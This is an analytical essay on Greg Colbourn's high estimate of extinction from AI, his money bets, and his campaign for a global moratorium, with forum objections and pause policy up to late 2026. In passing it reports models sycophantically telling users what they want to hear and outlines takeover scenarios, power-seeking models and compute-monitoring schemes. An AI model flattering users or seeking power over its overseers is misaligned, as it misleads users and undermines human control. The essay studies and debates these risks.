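This is some evidence against the view that training produces good behaviour only by luck. But models trained on human ratings tend to tell users what they want to hear, because raters sometimes prefer agreement to accuracy. Developers can therefore steer a model's behaviour, but not reliably. All of this evidence comes from systems that could not overpower their makers, so Colbourn's worry about getting it right on the first try remains.

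A commenter called titotal also questioned what a misaligned AI could do. Conquering the world is extremely hard, titotal wrote, and harder still for a mind whose enemies can inspect its brain while it plots. Colbourn answered that researchers can read out a model's trillion or so numbers without understanding them. He also said the AI needn't be anywhere near omnipotent, because hackers of roughly human ability could destroy civilisation if they were copied a million times and ran a million times faster. His reply about inspection is a good one. The hacker example shows how an AI could do terrible damage, but destroying civilisation is easier than killing everyone, and Colbourn moves between the two without saying which his 90% refers to.

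### The "suicide race"

Colbourn's high estimate matters partly because it supports his argument that AI companies should stop racing each other. With about eight billion people alive, a 10% risk of extinction means 800 million expected deaths, and a 90% risk means 7.2 billion. He supposes that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind might accept a 10% risk of extinction for a 90% chance of utopia, though nobody had given them a mandate to do so. He calls the gamble "suicidal and deranged" if the risk of extinction is 90% and the chance of utopia is 10%. Once the risk reaches 50%, he argues, the companies are in a suicide race, and the people running them should quit to save themselves.

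A commenter advised Colbourn to argue for 10% instead of 90%. The commenter thought 10% was much easier to defend and had the same practical implications, while an unconvincing 90% might lead people to ignore him altogether. Colbourn replied that he believed the 90% figure, and that others had argued for 10% for years without influencing the companies. The commenter suspected that the companies' leaders didn't really believe the 10% they talked about, in which case a higher number would hardly help.

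The commenter was right about policy. Governments don't normally let private firms take a 10% chance of killing everyone, whatever the firms hope to gain, so the case for stopping them doesn't depend on the risk being as high as 90%. The higher figure matters a good deal to the appeal to self-interest, because a person who expects enormous benefits from AGI might accept a 10% risk of death but would be foolish to accept 90%.

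### Two bets on the end of the world

Colbourn has also bet money on his beliefs. Nobody could collect on a bet after extinction, so the optimist pays first and the pessimist repays a larger sum if humanity survives. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) describes the larger of two such bets. Vasco Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe €20,000, adjusted for US inflation, in January 2028. Grilo plans to direct the money to animal welfare.

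Grilo's estimate of the risk of human extinction was far lower than Colbourn's, at about one in ten million a year. He started from the million years or so that a mammal species usually lasts, then cut the risk to a tenth because he thought humans keep tight control of AI development. Colbourn objected that there had been no significant technology for nearly all of that million years. He thought a better precedent was what *Homo sapiens* did to the other hominids.

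Colbourn receives 10,000 now and repays 20,000 if humanity survives to the deadline, so, ignoring interest, he breaks even if the chance of extinction by then is 50%. The 90% figure isn't directly comparable, because it is the chance of extinction given that somebody has built AGI. If AGI were the only danger, Colbourn would need about a 56% chance that it arrived early enough to kill everyone by the end of 2027 to break even, since 0.56 × 0.9 is roughly 0.5.

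Colbourn was slightly less pessimistic than that. According to Grilo, his median date for extinction was slightly after January 2028, so he expected to lose a little on the bet. He would have preferred a five-year term. In the comments he gave humanity about a 50% chance of surviving the next five years, and elsewhere in the thread he said it was "maybe 60% doomed". An overall risk of 60% is consistent with a 90% risk given AGI if there is about a one-in-three chance that nobody builds AGI, which is the outcome he hoped a moratorium would bring about.

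Zach Stein-Perlman pointed out that the bet was a bad deal even judged by Colbourn's own beliefs. Colbourn could have borrowed €10,000, given it to PauseAI and repaid perhaps €15,000 after four years, which is about 11% a year. The bet costs him about 21% a year on top of inflation. Colbourn answered that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no stable income. Loans against his cryptocurrency cost around 10% and might go above 15%, and he could lose the collateral. Even 15% would have been cheaper than the bet, but his main reason for betting was to show people how seriously he took the danger. He had hoped to bet against somebody who dismissed it altogether. He also expected his investments to more than double if the world survived.

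One commenter complained, rightly it seems, that bets made for publicity are worse evidence of what people believe. Colbourn's willingness to lose at least €10,000 in public is good evidence that he is sincere, but it doesn't show whether his probability was 60% or 30%. The outcome will also be weak evidence about his 90% estimate for P(doom|AGI). If 2028 arrives without AGI, he will have been too pessimistic about timing, but that estimate will remain untested.

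The second bet is smaller and runs for longer. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Bryan Caplan (2026), an economist who scoffs at the idea of extinction by AI, reports that he paid Colbourn $250, and that Colbourn will owe him $500 plus inflation if the world hasn't ended by 1 January 2030. Caplan had made the same bet with Yudkowsky in 2017. The break-even probability is again 50%, but Colbourn has two more years to be right. Caplan adds that people who really expected doom would be borrowing massively to enjoy their last years, and that he has never met one who claimed to be doing so. This objection fits Colbourn less well than it would fit someone who was nearly certain of doom and had given up. If the chance of doom were 50% or 60%, he would still have a large chance of living with the debt, and he was already selling assets to pay for a campaign to prevent the catastrophe.

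## The proposed moratorium and the dispute over campaigning for it

Colbourn thought that neither the AI companies' own rules nor tests of their models for dangerous abilities would be enough to prevent extinction. In *AGI rising* he asked for three things instead:

1. A worldwide pause on AGI development and on training any model larger than GPT-4, possibly with a return to the level of GPT-3.
2. Strictly enforced limits on compute and data, to prevent any system more powerful than GPT-3 until developers can make it "100% aligned".
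3. A public outcry by at least 100 million people from all around the world.

The proposed pause is not quite consistent with the proposed limits on compute and data, because the pause would leave GPT-4 in use and the limits would rule it out. Governments would probably find it much easier to ban a future model than to withdraw one that people already rely on, and Colbourn mentions withdrawing GPT-4 only as a possibility.

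Colbourn defined "100% aligned" as meaning that no prompt could get the model to do anything undesirable. In a footnote to his October 2023 sequel, he wrote that progress in aligning neural networks seems to be statistical and can only approach 100%. If he is right, no neural network could ever meet this condition, and a limit meant to buy time would become a permanent ban on all models above GPT-3.

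A hundred million people is about one in 80 of the world's population. Colbourn wanted many of them to come from populous countries such as India, Nigeria and Brazil, which had had little say over AI. He also wanted an alliance with campaigners on bias, job losses, privacy and copyright, who were asking for similar limits for other reasons. In October he noted that this could go wrong if governments responded to the worry about jobs by giving everyone a share of AI profits, which would do nothing to prevent extinction.

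### Uranium, cloning and Covid

Colbourn expected enforcement to be manageable because few companies make the chips needed for large training runs and few own big data centres. He wanted governments to treat chips like uranium and large clusters like enriched uranium, with the UN Security Council backing the agreement.

The comparison with enriched uranium works fairly well for supply, since TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced chips and a large data centre is hard to hide. But physics fixes the amount of uranium a bomb needs, while the compute needed for a given level of AI ability keeps falling. In Colbourn's October figures, better algorithms multiply effective compute by 2.5 each year. After five years at that rate, matching a model would take about a hundredth of the original compute (2.5^5 is roughly 98). Governments would have to lower the compute limit by the same factor or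 also restrict research on algorithms. Nobody knows what size of cluster would be "critical", either.

Nuclear controls have also slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it. India, Pakistan and North Korea built bombs anyway, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep theirs. Those five are also the permanent members of the Security Council, and each can veto a resolution. Since they include the United States and China, the Council could impose a halt only if the two leading AI powers were willing to accept one.

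Colbourn told a LessWrong commenter that with anything less than the UN Security Council, "we're toast". Britain convened the Council's first meeting on AI on 18 July 2023, and the Campaign for AI Safety, an advocacy group, reported that protesters gathered outside the Foreign Office in London to demand a pause on the largest training runs. The group called the meeting a great start but said the world needed a proper moratorium.

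Colbourn hoped that a taboo would reduce the need for policing. Biologists aren't planning underground laboratories for human cloning, he wrote, even though the technology might have made a lot of money, and even China imprisons people for such work. In the best-known Chinese case, a court imprisoned the scientist He Jiankui in 2019 for editing the genes of human embryos, but the babies had already been born, so the taboo hadn't prevented the violation. The world can live with an occasional violation of that kind, whereas Colbourn thinks a single unaligned AGI could kill everyone. AI companies also have far more money at stake than cloners did.

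Colbourn wanted an emergency lockdown of the AI industry and cited Covid as a precedent for acting quickly, since governments had closed down much of ordinary life within weeks. He acknowledged that an AI lockdown would be harder, because people would have to accept it before large numbers had died. Covid lockdowns were also temporary, and each government could lift its own when it chose, but a moratorium would need every country with large data centres to follow the same rule for years.

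Inspectors would then have to find out what a data centre had been computing. Otto, the commenter who got Colbourn to add the drafting of pause rules to his list, knew of only one paper on the subject, Yonadav Shavit's 2023 proposal for monitoring compute. In Shavit's scheme, chips would occasionally save a copy of the model weights held in their memory, and developers would keep records of their training runs. Inspectors could then check whether the recorded run would have produced those weights. Authorities would also track chip sales so that nobody could build up a secret stock. Colbourn thought the paper was great and wanted others to develop the proposal urgently.

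### What Colbourn asked readers to do

Most of Colbourn's list is ordinary campaigning. He urged readers to talk to friends and neighbours, write to newspapers, make memes, and start petitions. He also wanted them to lobby politicians, ask them to summon the heads of AI companies to hearings, and help draft policy. His other suggestions included demonstrations, ballot initiatives and, more tentatively, civil disobedience. Readers could also donate money or press their employers to take a public position.

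His advice about careers was more radical. He thought that people just starting in alignment research should consider switching to advocacy unless they were geniuses or had a significant new insight, because they wouldn't have time to become useful. This was probably bad advice for some of them. Somebody who started in May 2023 has had three and a half years, long enough for most of a PhD. A moratorium would also require these people, since its purpose is to give researchers time. Colbourn wrote in October that there were hundreds of PhDs' worth of safety work to do, enough to last at least five years.

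Colbourn told readers to consider how their efforts might backfire, as some alignment research had done by making AI more capable. But he also told them to drop everything else and stop spending months revising their Google Docs. He thought the time for talking politely to AI companies was over.

### The reception

The essay had 68 points and 35 comments on the EA Forum by March 2025, according to a list of posts by Colbourn. On LessWrong, its score fell to −5 within an hour and had recovered to only 13, from 24 votes, when Colbourn complained about the response in the comments. He pointed out that the site's most popular post ever, with 827 points, was a list of reasons why AGI would kill everyone. He concluded that users were so allergic to politics that they would rather lie down and die than do anything about the danger, and wrote "I'm done".

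Another user replied that many downvoters probably agreed that something should be done but disliked the tone or the particular actions. Colbourn's own examples support this reading. One of them, a post about slowing down AGI research, had 609 points and was seventh in the site's all-time ranking. His later appeals also did somewhat better on the EA Forum, where the October sequel had 73 points by March 2025 and a call for fellow donors had 92.

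Some readers already supported campaigning. One was convinced that raising awareness was now the top priority and asked for a ready-made presentation. Another, Otto, had left a job in the energy transition about two years earlier to found the Existential Risk Observatory, which had placed about ten articles in leading Dutch newspapers and helped pass a motion in the Dutch parliament. This was useful evidence that a small group could get attention from the press and politicians, though a parliamentary motion achieves much less than a treaty would.

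#### Acting alone or waiting for a plan

Ulisse Mini downvoted the essay for fear of "flailing", meaning hasty action that does harm, such as spreading bad arguments or turning AI safety into a partisan issue. Mini also mentioned the unilateralist's curse. When many people can each take a risky step on their own, whoever most underestimates the harm is likely to take it, even if nearly everyone else would hold back. Mini tentatively approved of activism and government action, but wanted a prominent warning.

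Colbourn compared alignment researchers to climate scientists and the new campaigners to climate activists, and said both were necessary. He doubted that activists could ever do as much damage as people worried about AI had already done by founding OpenAI and Anthropic. This is a strange defence, because both companies are good examples of Mini's point. On Colbourn's account, the well-meaning people who founded them relied on their own judgement and made the danger worse.

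A commenter named Peter described the essay as a call to arms without the strategy, weapons or logistics to support it. He wanted the AI safety community to choose a leader or a process for setting strategy, and then work out who needed to do what. He advised campaigners to test messages on small groups before using them on the public, and to read the research on when civil disobedience works before trying it. He thought they might otherwise reach only each other, as he believed many vegan activists do, or make the public associate AI safety with ill-informed pessimists.

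Colbourn liked these suggestions but thought they would take years. He asked whether governments had done all this before the Covid lockdowns, and whether Peter could get out of his other commitments for the next three to six months.

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller gave a better reply to Peter. After several weeks of arguing about AI on Twitter, he had found it very hard to predict which messages would catch on, and a central committee would have the same difficulty. An anonymous meme account, for example, had become surprisingly influential. Miller also thought a loose movement was safer, because an embarrassing tweet would reflect on the person who wrote it rather than on an organisation.

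Miller was probably right about messages but too optimistic about reputations, because people judge movements by their individual supporters whether or not there is a formal organisation. An EA Forum user later cited Colbourn's friendly comments about Stop AI, a protest group, as evidence of a meaningful connection between it and effective altruism. Colbourn replied that he had left effective altruism, and that Stop AI was clearly committed to non-violence because it had expelled a member who started talking about violence.

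#### Whether a pause is the best use of effort

Magnus, who had doubted the fast takeoff, also objected to Colbourn's advice to stop cooperating with AI companies. Magnus was particularly concerned about s-risks, risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. People working with a company might persuade it to add safeguards against the very worst outcomes if control fails, and a hostile campaign might make this harder.

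Colbourn at first took this to mean that companies might cause suffering out of spite if campaigners upset them. After Magnus explained, Colbourn said s-risks seemed unlikely and that an AI would more probably destroy all life as a side effect of rearranging the solar system. He granted that the risk of suffering from people misusing AI could be quite high in the nearer term, but considered this another reason to shut everything down. He also thought it would be very hard to persuade people to give up on survival to prevent fates worse than death. Magnus had not asked anyone to do that, and said that even someone who cared only about survival might do better to work on something other than a slowdown.

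Colbourn and Magnus disagreed about where additional time and money should go. Colbourn thought that either researchers would solve alignment in time, which he considered very unlikely, or there would have to be a pause, and he challenged Magnus to name ten alternatives. But even if a pause would do more good than anything else, campaigning for one might not. To use invented numbers, if a pause would cut the risk of extinction from 90% to 10%, and £1 million of campaigning raised the chance of a pause by a thousandth of a percentage point, the money would reduce the risk by 0.0008 percentage points. If spending the same amount on safety measures reduced the risk by 0.001 points, that would be the better choice. Colbourn therefore needed a further argument for campaigning. He could reply, for example, that it was so short of money in 2023 that early donations would have had an unusually large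 effect.

Magnus also warned of a backlash from people who want faster progress. Under another of Colbourn's posts, a commenter thought that alarmist demands for a complete stop might speed up AI development by making it easy for companies to dismiss more careful proposals. Colbourn believed that loud calls for a moratorium would slow the race even if they failed, giving campaigners time to win further delays.

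### From a pause to a stop

Colbourn's October 2023 sequel is clearer about what he wanted. He replaced the word "pause" with "stop" because he argued that no serious halt would be temporary or confined to one country. It could begin locally, partially or for a fixed period, as long as the goal remained a global, indefinite stop. Development could restart if nearly all experts agreed that AI could be made safe from causing extinction, or if the world's people voted to go ahead, though ideally both conditions would be met.

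The expert condition is looser than "100% aligned", since it requires only a plan with a high chance of avoiding extinction. The democratic condition is looser still. Colbourn would accept a vote to go ahead even if experts put the risk at 10%, perhaps because people needed AGI to solve other problems. His main objection to companies taking such a gamble was that they had no mandate for it. He doubted that the public would want to take it, based mostly on a survey of Americans, but allowed that people in other countries might be more willing.

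Colbourn also answered the worry that chips and algorithms would accumulate during a pause, so that AI would leap forward when the pause ended. He said governments would raise the limits gradually and test models at each stage. This is a reasonable answer if the agreement holds until then, but it does not address the risk that one country leaves early with years of unused hardware.

The commenter riceissa agreed with most of the post but thought campaigners were not being honest about how long a stop might last, which on some views could be millions of years. riceissa described the choice for people alive now as either a 10% chance of utopia in their lifetime and a 90% chance of extinction, or near-certain death from old age followed by a good future for their descendants. Many people, riceissa suggested, might prefer to gamble, especially if they were old or ill. titotal objected that there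 were many other possibilities, such as an AGI that was expensive and unreliable, or one that people caught early and defeated.

Colbourn responds to this trade by arguing that medicine can cure ageing without AGI, though it may take longer. In the comments on *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?*, he asked what chance of death a critic would accept for a shot at immortality. That is a fair question for somebody in good health but harder to put to somebody with a year to live, and riceissa was right that campaigners for a very long stop should say so.

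A very long stop would also be hard to enforce. Another EA Forum user has argued that if the rest of science keeps advancing, AGI will become easier to build until governments have to either watch every computer or stop scientific progress altogether. Colbourn had earlier replied to a similar objection that governments could control hardware research too, that computers already report a lot of data, and that much of the enforcement would come from a taboo. His reply is more convincing for a ten-year stop than for a hundred-year one.

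#### The case for conditional limits

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic who posts as evhub, put the chance of doom at around 80% but called a global stop "basically unworkable". He preferred responsible scaling policies, under which a company tests its models for dangerous abilities as they grow and stops if it cannot show that it has adequate safeguards. Companies would adopt these policies voluntarily at first, and governments would later make them compulsory.

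A commenter called Akash asked what would happen if one company's model showed signs of seeking power while several rivals were only a few months behind. Hubinger said the government would block the leading company until the company could show, for example, that it understood the model well enough to continue. If it could not, he said, its rivals would catch up and be blocked at the same point. He added that this would be safe as long as regulators had put the barrier in the right place.

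Colbourn considered "responsible scaling" an oxymoron with AGI so close, and didn't trust anyone to recognise a nearly dangerous model in time. His concern was reasonable, since a test that missed the danger would let the company continue. But Hubinger's scheme would require less of governments at the start, and companies could keep building models that pass. It also has the same difficulty with foreign rivals as a stop, because a barrier in one country doesn't restrain companies in another. Hubinger's position is awkward for Colbourn in any case, because Hubinger is nearly as pessimistic as he is and still rejects his remedy.

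### Colbourn's own campaign

Colbourn followed his own advice in July 2023 by offering free accommodation, food and a stipend at his Blackpool hotel to people working towards a moratorium, in *Apply to CEEALAR to do AGI moratorium work* (Colbourn, 2023). By January 2024 he had given more than $150,000 to people and projects trying to slow AI down. He felt isolated as a donor, and in *Funding circle aimed at slowing down AI* (Colbourn, 2024) he looked for four to six people to each commit about $100,000 that year.

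Colbourn announced that he would step down after nearly seven years in charge of the hotel to spend more time on the campaign. In *Greg_Colbourn's Shortform*, he also reported giving $180,000 to PauseAI and its American counterpart, and said such efforts were pretty much the only way humanity would survive the next five to ten years. When readers objected, he put the probability of this at about 80%, with the rest covering longer timelines or luck. One reader agreed that campaigning for a pause was probably the most neglected kind of safety work, but thought the world needed more of every kind.

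He then opened a second house next door to the hotel. In *Pause House, Blackpool*, Colbourn (2025) offered a room, vegan food and, for those who needed it, £50 a week in exchange for at least 20 hours a week of work towards a pause. By then he was drifting away from effective altruism, the movement the hotel was named after. His X profile now describes him as "Ex-EA", because of what he sees as the movement's opposition to a pause and its support for Anthropic. He has urged Anthropic's employees to resign publicly and sell their shares.

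### Pause policy by December 2026

Calls for a moratorium have become more respectable since Colbourn's essay, and most versions are narrower. In October 2025, according to EA Crux Project's *Pause Advocacy*, more than 700 people, including Nobel laureates, signed a Statement on Superintelligence. They called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was both strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. Colbourn had set similar conditions in 2023 but would have accepted either one. The proposed ban would cover only AI far beyond human ability, so it would allow many models that he wanted to prohibit.

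The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported that the policy writer Dean Ball and others complained that the signatories had not explained how a ban would work. Scott Alexander replied that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out the details. One earlier attempt to do so, the contest *Student competition for drafting a treaty on moratorium* (2023), asked for a treaty that would ban training any model with more than 500 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Colbourn had suggested a limit 350 times higher, at GPT-3's size of 175 billion parameters. Otto later proposed a more modest treaty, under which countries would halt unsafe training only once AI came close to escaping human control. In July 2026 he announced a paper on whether a pause is enforceable.

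By early September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development, according to the EA Forum's *AI moratorium* page. Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, has said that a pause would let other nations exploit AI to Britain's disadvantage. PauseAI replied in *UK Technology Secretary overlooks risks posed by AI* that it wanted an international agreement, not a halt by Britain alone. But Kendall's objection would still apply to any agreement that a major AI power refused to sign.

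Colbourn's mass movement of 100 million people has not appeared. In February 2026 about 300 people marched past the offices of OpenAI and other technology companies in London, which PauseAI UK called the largest protest ever held solely about the risks of AI. The march did bring about the alliance he had recommended. According to PauseAI (2026), the organisers included Pull the Plug, a group concerned with the harm AI is already doing, and the two groups turned out in equal numbers.

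By mid-September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had also addressed the speed of AI development in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which the EA Forum lists among its posts on a moratorium. Colbourn wants development to stop, whereas pacing it still means continuing it.

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has come closer to the kind of international agreement Colbourn had in mind, though he did not propose a halt to training. On 30 November 2026 he called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents.
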